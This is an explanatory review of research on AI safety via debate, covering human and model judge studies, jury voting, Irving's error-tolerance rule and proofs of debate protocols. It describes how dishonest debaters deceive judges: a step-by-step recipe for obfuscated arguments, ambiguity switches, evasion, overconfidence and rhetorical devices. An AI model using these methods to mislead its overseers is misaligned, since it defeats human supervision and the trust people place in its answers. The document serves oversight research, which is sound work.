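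The two measures can differ widely in training. Suppose 70% of a model's solutions are right. One judge accepts 95% of all solutions, whether right or wrong, so its verdict is correct 68% of the time, but the model gains nothing from being right. Another judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Its verdict is correct only 42.5% of the time, but a right solution is four times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, which makes this judge far more useful for training. Arcadia Alignment also argues that a judge needs only to be informative on average. This could explain why the solver in the smaller project kept improving while its judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

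In a small test of their measure, Sudhir and colleagues used 100 grade-school mathematics problems and gave some debaters a calculator that the judge didn't have. They scored the results with a variant of the formula, 2(*p*ₜ − *p*𝒇), which has a maximum of 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, compared with 1.24 for the judge's own opinion and 1.23 for a single argument. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the model, scored below 0.4, apparently because the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. Lengthening debates from two turns to four had no significant effect. The researchers note that, in theory, longer debates should help only on harder problems than these.

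The new measure also has limits. It compares a model told to argue for the truth with the same model told to argue for a falsehood, and training may make a model lie more convincingly than a prompt does. Because the measure is an average, it could look good even if the judge accepts a few disastrous falsehoods, so the researchers suggest also looking at the worst cases. If a developer plans to use debates after training to decide whether to trust particular answers, the relevant measure is the judge's accuracy.

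Theory also gives a reason to worry about the judge's mistakes during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classic theorems assume the debaters already know what the judge will accept. A winning honest strategy may exist that no training process can find. In the paper's model, debaters face a series of yes-or-no questions, see the judge's verdict after each debate, and never learn the true answers. They know only a set of possible judges that includes the real one.

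They construct problems on which opposing debaters never learn, though cooperating debaters would learn after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that for any constant *d* above 1, there is a problem that debaters can learn with at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong *k* times, any learner's mistakes on that problem grow at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes in the long run. These are worst cases, and wrong verdicts may do less harm on real tasks. But a judge with a low error rate can still train a model with a much higher one, which matters more if the judges are people whose errors follow from their existing beliefs.

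## Human judges with wrong beliefs and under rhetorical pressure

People judge arguments partly by what they already believe. Even so, two recent studies found that debates between AI models made people more accurate, including many who started with a false belief about the topic. But the judges in these studies were still wrong 30% to 42% of the time, and a third study shifted verdicts by giving one side rhetorical tricks. As remedies, researchers have proposed replacing single judges with juries and using debate rules that allow for some human error.

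### Beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues wanted claims that have a right answer but that most people know little about. They chose ten topics, including nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of claims about each. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false claim is that the United States paid for exploratory research into such flights and gave up when they proved unviable.

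Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably prefer the false claim. The researchers therefore asked about the general belief first, and recruited roughly equal numbers of people who were right about it and people who were wrong.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the pair for three rounds. In the supersonic debate, one debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The researchers had told judges not to look anything up, and no program marked which statements were genuine, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

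Each of the 507 participants took part in only one debate or consultancy, and most chose between the same two claims before and after it:

| What people read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser (consultancy) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
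| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The main result, in the second row, covers 92 people. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 switched to the true claim, while only four of the 38 who started out right switched away from it. In consultancy, about as many people switched to the truth (16) as away from it (18). Consultancy also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although they became no more accurate.

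With only 92 judges, the 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which doesn't rule out guessing. This group also started unusually low. The people in the last two rows read the same kind of debate before their discussions and improved by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Together, the three groups that answered the same question before and after a debate went from about 48% to 59%.

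People who began with a false general belief made the largest gains in accuracy, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they were still wrong more often than right after the debates. Those who began with a true belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%.

Judges' confidence gave some indication of which verdicts to trust. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who reported a confidence of at least 85. But a supervisor who kept only these confident verdicts would discard 72% of the total, and a quarter of those kept would still be wrong.

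Results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not significant, and that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models were still far more accurate than the human judges, probably because the models had already seen the facts in training, so debate could add little. The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Debate then significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but none of the other three large models and none of the small ones.

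Answering these questions requires facts rather than long chains of reasoning, and no outside experts checked the claims. The study therefore shows that people can revise a mistaken belief after a short debate, but it can't show whether they could follow a complicated one.

### Beliefs about contested claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people have firm opinions. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks do. Copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, citing sources, and judges could ask questions.

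Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and skeptical judges.

Consultancy harmed the mainstream judges most, lowering their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. That drop accounts for about half of the study's most prominent figure, a 15.2-point advantage for debate over consultancy in these judges' final accuracy. Among skeptics, the advantage was 4.7 points and not significant.

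Of the judges who began with the right answer and then heard a single adviser, GPT-4o, argue against it, only 49% kept it. In debates, where another debater defended the right answer, far fewer mainstream judges abandoned it.

It is less clear that debate overcame anyone's prior beliefs. Skeptics began at 62.0% accuracy and mainstream judges at 64.2%, so a person's general outlook on the pandemic hardly predicted whether they would get these claims right. The study by Carro and colleagues was the harder test because people with false general beliefs began 42 points behind, and those beliefs still had a visible effect after the debate.

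The judges were also overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%, and 0.335 after consultancies.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

In both studies, the consultant defended a false answer about half of the time. People who use real AI systems, by contrast, know that the system is usually right, so they have a reason to defer to it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias* by giving 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then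 spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they researched it, even when the answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it and took that as support. Half of the participants also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. When the answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a layperson toward the truth. The lists didn't help, as participants with one were right 73% of the time and those without one 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people who accepted every answer without checking would have done as well.

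The researchers did not test debates with several rounds, and they caution that their results imply little about stronger methods. If anything, the failure they describe suggests that an opponent could help, because an opponent has a reason to find the contrary evidence that these participants missed. In a preliminary experiment, people who chatted with GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, and people who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds that the paired arguments improved accuracy on the questions GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so even this group did no better than if they had accepted all its answers.

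Recchia and colleagues also knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method had helped people supervise a leading model better than open consultancy did. The debate experiments of Rahman and Carro don't fill this gap, because their consultants could not choose which side to argue.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations about general knowledge questions from Bowman's 2022 chat experiment, which had seemed to show that a simple method worked. They suspect that participants did well by answering what they knew themselves and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. It can't explain the results on the experiment's other questions, which were about QuALITY stories that participants had no time to read.

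### Rhetoric on either side

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used four short detective stories to test whether style can win a debate regardless of the truth. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often blamed. Both gave a factual opening, an argument and a rebuttal, and the judges saw only the debate.

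The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four devices. Some versions kept returning to the facts in that side's opening, so that the first impression would anchor the judge. Others were much longer, relied on a fallacy such as a straw man, or used legal and forensic jargon. For each device, the researchers rewrote the side accusing the culprit in half of the debates and the side accusing the innocent suspect in the other half, to separate the device's effect from any advantage of being right. Each of 369 participants judged one debate, drawn from the 64 rewritten versions and four originals.

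The side that spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it used a device and 49.7% when its opponent did. The researchers estimate that a device moves judgments 8.6 points toward the side using it, which is half of this gap (*p* = 0.002). The estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was statistically significant on its own. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not be due to length alone.

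In the original debates, which used no rhetorical devices, the first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts, more than when it used one. Only 72 people judged these debates, so the figure is imprecise. Still, the evidence that rhetoric helped is clearer for the second speaker than for the first.

Liu and colleagues also screened each rewritten debate with six model judges, keeping it only if at least one judge changed its verdict toward the side using the device and none changed the other way. The 8.6 points therefore come from rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and ordinary debates would probably contain less of it. Training also selects for arguments that persuade the judge, as Kenton and colleagues saw when their critics learned to sway a model judge, so the estimate may be more relevant to trained debaters than to prompted ones.

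A more serious limitation is that the opponent's speeches were unchanged from the original debate, so nobody pointed out a straw man or translated the jargon into plain English. Debate depends on the opponent doing this. The experiment therefore shows that judges are vulnerable to unanswered rhetoric, but not whether a reply would have protected them.

The debates didn't improve accuracy much, even without the devices. Judges named the culprit about 52% of the time overall and about 51% in the original debates. Accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest.

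In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a party. Fiona Duncan stole it, and the clue is the marks that high heels left in the carpet. The other suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence for their verdicts, 29 were right, compared with four of the 16 who gave other reasons. One judge, who had read a version with an especially wordy case against the colonel, found that case more persuasive and picked him, because the judge thought the pockets offered a better opportunity than the dents in the carpet.

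Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers attribute this difference to speaking order. But each story was debated in only one order, and the honest debater happened to speak first in the two easiest stories, so the difference could be due to the stories instead.

Few people could tell when a debater was using a device. They reported bias in 55% of the rewritten debates, but also in 49% of the originals. The 88 people who correctly named the side using a device had voted for that side less often than the others (48% against 63%). But they named it after voting, and people may look harder for faults in a side they have just rejected. They were no better than the others at finding the culprit. Being familiar with a device didn't protect people from it, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

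### Allowing for systematic errors

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision. For debate, the main concern is systematic error, which persists through training because a debater can learn to exploit it. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over the course of training.

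In May 2025, Irving proposed a way to tolerate some of these errors in a post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The proposal applies to debates that end in small questions for a person to answer, like the single lookup in the example of the disputed total. It assumes that people get few of these questions wrong, although nobody knows which ones:

Pr(*H*(*x*) is wrong) ≤ ε, when *x* is drawn from μ

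*H*(*x*) is the person's answer to question *x*, ε is a small fraction, and μ describes how often each question comes up.

Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Under the new rule, Bob may choose a set of questions and replace the person's answers with his own, as long as the set makes up at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from the distribution μ.

If Alice defends a false claim by relying on questions that people get wrong, Bob can include those questions in his set and supply the right answers. But when Alice's claim is true, he can also use the rule dishonestly to replace right answers with wrong ones. Alice can therefore win only with an argument that still holds no matter which set of answers of that size is wrong.

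Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may replace ten answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, he can replace it and win. If instead the majority of answers to 41 separate questions decides the claim, Alice still wins by 21 to 20 even if Bob replaces ten answers and the person gets ten others wrong.

This protection also makes some true claims impossible to defend. In the example of the disputed total, the outcome depends on one entry in a list. Bob could steer the debate toward an entry he had chosen to overwrite, and Alice would lose even if she were honest.

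Irving also pointed out a problem with μ. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer toward strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. Measuring errors on the questions debaters actually raise would avoid this, but then it is much harder to believe that people get few of them wrong.

A commenter raised the opposite worry. If μ covers every question people might face, only a tiny share are relevant to any particular dispute. Bob could then overwrite all the relevant ones, and Alice could hardly ever win unless she could prove her claim without the judge's help.

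The rule is also hard to carry out, because a list of all the questions Bob wants to overwrite would be too long to write down. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking it about each question as it arises. The copy would start afresh each time, so it couldn't adapt its choices to the course of the debate, and the organizers could test it on random questions to check that it didn't overwrite too many. But the copy would have to work out in advance which answers to challenge, and Irving had no full solution to this.

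Someone would still have to choose ε, which is difficult for questions that have no answer key. One suggestion in the comments was to compare ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The human experiments described here don't provide a value for ε because they measured verdicts on whole debates, not answers to the small questions at the end of a debate.

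### Juries

Another approach is to use several judges. Carro and colleagues credit the case for this to Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, who argued in June 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Their argument was theoretical, and they also warned that a jury whose members share a bias will preserve it.

The arithmetic of voting shows why this matters. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

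*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Taking a majority vote among judges helps only if each judge is right more than half the time. When each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, but when each is right only 44% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 41%.

Carro and colleagues simulated group votes by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, which existed only in the analysis. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (*p* = 0.028). With a simple majority, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

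Most of this improvement comes from the debate, because the earlier figures are also group votes. The gain from voting is small, from 61.3% for single judges in the larger pool to 65.3% for groups, and with 72 groups it could easily be chance.

The results also depended heavily on what group members believed at the start. After the debate, a simple majority was right in 83.3% of the groups where most members had begun with a true belief about the topic, but in only 41.7% of those where most had begun with a false one. Single judges in the main debate experiment had scored 70.2% when they began with a true belief and 44.4% when they began with a false one, so voting seems to have helped only the groups that mostly started out right. If most people are wrong about a topic, most members of a randomly drawn jury will usually start out wrong too.

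Discussion didn't help people either. Groups that talked for three to ten minutes went from 63.0% to 62.2%. People who discussed the debate with two models, one arguing for each claim, went from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

The evidence about diversity is clearer for panels of models. When every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, voting produced no significant gain, and seven judges did no better than three. Requiring a panel of three to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When panels of three didn't have to agree, members tended to give in to the majority, and those in the minority gave in more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%).

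In panels of different models with different personas, minorities that were wrong gave in more often than minorities that were right. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. This supports the claim that a jury needs diversity. But the researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which helped, and they didn't try voting with diverse panels.

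These juries heard debaters argue for claims the researchers had assigned, and none of the debaters was trying to exploit the jury. A trained debater could look for claims that most of a jury would get wrong.

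## Debates about physics puzzles, and arguments too large to check

Christiano had already helped run debates when he predicted in 2022 that successful ones might have to be complicated. At OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, he, Beth Barnes and others had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who found the puzzles confusing. Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, and the team kept adding rules to stop them. Then the team found a dishonest strategy it couldn't stop: making an argument so large that nobody can find the mistake in it.

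### Puzzles that confuse the judge

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare supervising AI to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. A lazy or wrong answer can then earn as much as a right one. The team wanted debate rules that would let a layperson get correct answers from two competing experts.

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need an understanding of physics but little calculation. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. Judges could read the whole question, so the debaters' advantage was that they understood it better. The team avoided questions that even the debaters couldn't explain. It had trouble with one about slinkies because nobody on the team could explain their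 odd behavior, although it is easy to film.

The researchers would have been satisfied with either rules that held up against the hardest questions and the most devious debaters, or a clear reason why no rules could work for at least some kinds of question. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes, because they thought honesty should have an obvious advantage, not one that shows up only in statistics. Most of the debates took place within the team, whose members looked for ways to cheat. The work therefore produced a series of problems and fixes, and provides little evidence about how much debate improves accuracy.

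### Escaping in free-form debate

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and crowdworkers judged the debates. The crowdworkers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

One reason was that debaters evaded questions. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" density meant and added a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides began repeating their best points.

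More careful reading wouldn't have solved this. As Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021), a layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to pursue. The physicists do know, so the rules should use their knowledge.

Dishonest debaters could also win by choosing a misleading way to break down the problem, then making statements that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. If the honest debater spent the debate attacking this approach, the judge never heard a proper case for the right answer.

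The team responded with a structured debate. Both sides write at the same time, so neither can set the terms first. Each makes a case of two to four claims, totaling at most 250 characters, and then objects to the other's claims or to the way they fit together. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, in which both sides again support their positions with smaller claims. This recursion, as the team called it, continues until no challenged objections remain or the debate reaches a fixed depth. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate.

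This is the halving game from the disputed total, adapted to ordinary language. But words are harder to split up than sums, and the structure created new opportunities for cheating. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed several further repairs:

- A dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but together suggested something false. The honest debater had no false claim to pick. The new rules also allowed a round about whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer.
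- A dishonest debater could keep steering the debate back to the same question, so that it never ended. Under the new rules, choosing the next topic costs a small part of the debater's score. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can earn this back by exposing it, while a dishonest one who attacks a sound argument keeps paying and finds nothing.
- A dishonest debater could gain by being overconfident. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, the exaggerated figure will look better 98% of the time. The team therefore scored probabilities instead of counting wins. On a logarithmic scale like the one Michael's group later used for its judges, the honest figure averages −0.14 and the exaggerated one −0.27.

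### The iceberg

Arguments of 250 characters are short enough for a judge to check, but they leave a lot undefined. Suppose a debater says that there are five primes up to 10, three of them up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), because the debater has counted 5 twice. But the debater can defend whichever count the opponent disputes by saying that that group includes 5.

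The ambiguity was harder to spot in a puzzle about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so the iceberg displaces 900 milliliters. Of that submerged volume, 600 milliliters might be ice and 300 air. When the air escapes, the weight hardly changes, so the iceberg still displaces 900 milliliters and no water spills. The submerged volume is now all ice, so the amount of ice below the waterline has grown by half.

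The dishonest argument depends on using "the iceberg" to mean two different things. If the honest debater disputes that displacement increases, the dishonest debater can say they meant only the ice. If the honest debater accepts that meaning and disputes that the water spills, the dishonest debater can say they meant the ice and the air together. Explaining the switch takes up much of the honest debater's 250 characters, and judges often failed to follow the explanation.

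Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. The team instead used cross-examination, in which they save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. Like the saved copies in Irving's 2025 proposal, this copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't choose the meaning that best suits the debater's later arguments.

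In the iceberg debate, the honest side asks the copy whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the answer is only the ice, the honest side attacks the last step, because water spills only if the total displacement increases. If the answer is both, it attacks the claim about sinking, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy gives different answers when asked several times, the honest side shows the judge the contradiction. A copy that refuses to answer is harder to deal with, but the team hoped the honest side could rephrase the question and then show the judge the evasion.

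The debaters in these experiments were people, so the team needed substitutes for saved copies. In one version, debaters told each other beforehand how they would answer such questions, and they replayed the debate from the earlier point if an answer was unexpected. In another, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions.

Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. They also proved that, in theory, it lets debate settle any problem in NEXP, a class believed to be larger than PSPACE. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in time exponential in the question's length, so the solutions themselves can be exponentially long. A judge could never read such a solution. But if the opponent can hold a debater to every detail of it by questioning saved copies of that debater, the opponent can find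 an inconsistency small enough for the judge to see.

By August 2020 the team was confident enough to look for outside opponents. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception". They would argue the dishonest side against trained honest debaters, and screened judges would have five minutes to judge the final round. The team expected the honest side to win if it understood its answer and had practiced a little.

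### Knowing that an argument is wrong, but not where

The team had already run into a problem these rules didn't address. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was sure that, without friction, they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used the Bernoulli principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water should go farther. As the honest debater, she believed this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

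She could still have made the argument about perpetual motion, but the judge would then have had to decide which of two large arguments was stronger overall. Debate is supposed to avoid this by narrowing the dispute to something small.

Barnes and Christiano called arguments like this obfuscated and described how to build one deliberately. The dishonest debater looks for a smaller claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and supports each statement in the same way. The debater doesn't need to know which of the claims are false.

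Formal logic shows why this works. Let *F* be the false answer and *A* a statement that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Together these claims prove *F*, which is false, so one of them must be false. The first is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, so the honest debater can't tell which claim is wrong without knowing whether *A* is true.

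To defend the two claims, the dishonest debater picks two more uncertain statements, *B* and *C*, and splits each claim in two:

| Supports | Claim | False only when |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | If *B*, then *A* | *A* is false and *B* is true |
| *A* | If "if *B*, then *A*" is true, then *A* | *A* and *B* are both false |
| If *A*, then *F* | If *C*, then "if *A*, then *F*" | *A* and *C* are both true |
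| If *A*, then *F* | If the claim in the row above is true, then "if *A*, then *F*" | *A* is true and *C* is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Splitting them again gives eight claims, still with only one false, and after ten levels there are 1,024.

This undermines the method that worked for the list of 1,024 numbers, where Bob knew which half contained Alice's one false figure. If he has to guess the half each time, as he would with an obfuscated argument, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching that figure, so the judge will almost certainly decide for Alice. He would need about 710 separate debates to have an even chance of exposing the error.

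If eight of the figures were false, his chance in each debate would rise to 1 in 128. If Alice's total could be wrong only when at least half of her figures were wrong, checking one figure at random would expose the error at least half the time. So debate can still work for large arguments that would fail only if they contained many mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the simplest case similarly. If a claim rests on *q* smaller ones and the honest debater knows only that one is false, they have to give each a 1/*q* chance of being false.

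### When this can happen

An obfuscated argument can succeed only if a few mistakes are enough to make it invalid and it is too large for anyone to find them by checking steps at random. Both debaters may know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the mistakes are. The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that anyone could have found a mistake if there were one.

An expert can know the right answer and still be unable to find the flaw in a wrong argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often don't reach their conclusions by steps that a layperson could check. They use concepts that took years to learn, and they trust these partly because they have worked before. An argument that spells everything out for a layperson can be so long and so unfamiliar in structure that the expert's intuition no longer helps.

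Language models may have the same difficulty with what they learn from data. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. Barnes told Filan that, in theory, a debater could defend the rule by stating how well it did on each half of the training data and letting the opponent dispute one half. But an efficient model wouldn't remember how well the rule did on each example, so neither debater could argue well in this way.

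### The judge's dilemma

Sound arguments can also be long, with steps that depend on one another just as much. Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for their physics puzzles, and one already had around 30 claims when it was less than half complete. At the ends of its branches, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to prefer the honest side.

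They illustrate the problem by asking whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has smaller prime factors. The honest debater shows that RSA-2048 fails a standard test for primes, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but can't say which. A debater who could always say which might be able to find the factors by trying different values of *X*, which the example assumes is too hard. But the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the proof, saying that it must contain an error that they can't find.

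A judge would probably get this case right. The honest debater could explain that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so the opponent should have found any error in the proof. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano saw no comparable difference between the honest and dishonest arguments.

Checking a few steps doesn't help much either. Suppose a judge thinks that an argument of 1,024 steps is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one mistake. If the judge checks a step at random and finds it correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.02%. To be 95% sure, the judge would have to check 971 steps without finding a mistake.

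If a judge trusted large arguments when the opponent couldn't point to a flaw, dishonest debaters would win by making their arguments larger and more confusing, and training would reward them for it. If the judge distrusted such arguments, a dishonest debater could defeat a sound but complicated case just by insisting that it must be wrong somewhere.

Irving and colleagues' theorem avoids this dilemma by assuming optimal play, so the honest debater can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial computing time, debate can be trusted only for problems in a class called MA. These are essentially problems for which one debater can write out a complete proof and an efficient judge, who may use random checks, can verify it. MA is much smaller than PSPACE or NEXP. Debate could still handle arguments too large for an unaided person, but only if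 they are small compared with the computation used to train the model.

### Replies

One commenter on the December post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand, in language the judge can understand, and then quote each other's contradictions and unsupported statements. Barnes and Christiano's team agreed that this would work and said it was close to how they imagined using debate in practice. But it works only for arguments short enough to write out in full. For those arguments, a developer could also train a model to read every step and look for mistakes, without an elaborate debate.

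Another commenter thought the honest debater should start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The team called this the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons would be hard to defend. An experienced physicist may feel a certain approach makes a problem needlessly messy without being able to prove it to a layperson. Barnes told Filan that she might become suspicious of an argument about mechanics if it used forces where energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

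Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, expected debate to fail once arguments became complex enough. He hoped it would first help people find a better way of aligning AI, but had no strong view on whether it would. A commenter on the post proposed having people judge each step of an argument on its own, as with the steps of a mathematical proof. This would make the judge harder to manipulate, but it wouldn't expose an obfuscated argument, because nearly every step of one is correct.

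Barnes and Christiano turned to a different idea, which Barnes called imitative generalization. A model would express what it had learned from data in a form that people could examine, such as a book of rules for recognizing dog breeds. People would judge whether the rules were plausible and test them on known examples. Debaters could then appeal to these rules without going through all the data again. Barnes said nobody had a practical version yet.

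### How common the problem might be

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They also believed that many important decisions depend on arguments too large and too fragile for debate to verify.

Their evidence was limited. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and hadn't established the result firmly enough that others should necessarily believe it. A commenter asked whether the team had tested if other experts could find the flaws, and was told it hadn't done so systematically. The physics debates show that a knowledgeable person can fail to find a flaw in a wrong argument, but not how often a good opponent would fail or how often a judge would be fooled.

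Even so, Barnes said that debate now looked much less powerful than the team had hoped. She wanted someone to run proper experiments, but doubted that a reassuring result from human debaters would be conclusive. People don't usually argue this way and may be bad at it, while a model rewarded for winning could become very good at it. As Li and colleagues note, later theoretical work has treated the problem as a major obstacle. This work has looked for rules under which an honest debater can win without finding the flaw.

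## Debate rules that come with proofs

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument knows that it is wrong but loses because they can't find the mistake. Since Barnes and Christiano described this problem, theorists have written several sets of debate rules that avoid it for some kinds of argument, and have proved that the rules work under stated assumptions. Researchers have hardly begun to try these rules with language models.

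A proof of this kind must establish two properties. Completeness means that if the first debater, Alice, is right, she can win whatever her opponent does. Soundness means that if she is wrong, the second debater, Bob, can beat her. Irving and colleagues' 2018 theorem establishes both, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power. The newer proofs have to give the honest side a strategy that a real computer could carry out.

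The proofs also treat human judgment as a black box. The judge can ask a person a question and get an answer, but nobody can see how the person reached it. The debaters don't have to ask anyone, because the proofs assume they can predict what people would answer.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) use the example of a developer who trains a model to draft contracts. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars, so the developer wants every passage checked, but can't pay lawyers to read every draft. Their goal is for a person to have to judge only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

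In the simplest version of their rules, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, including each point where she relies on a human judgment. Bob then names one step he says is wrong and lists the earlier steps it depends on. The judge checks only that step. If it is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does. This cross-examination could replace many rounds in the game with the disputed total.

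If solving a problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, so a million-step problem takes about 20 times as much work to debate as to solve. The judge needs the same number of human judgments for any *T*. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The researchers call this "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both have a manageable amount of work.

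Obfuscation fails under these rules because Bob can carry out the same steps and compare the results. A dishonest Alice also has to write out her argument in full. To show step by step that a 617-digit number has no factors, she would have to check more candidates than any computer could list.

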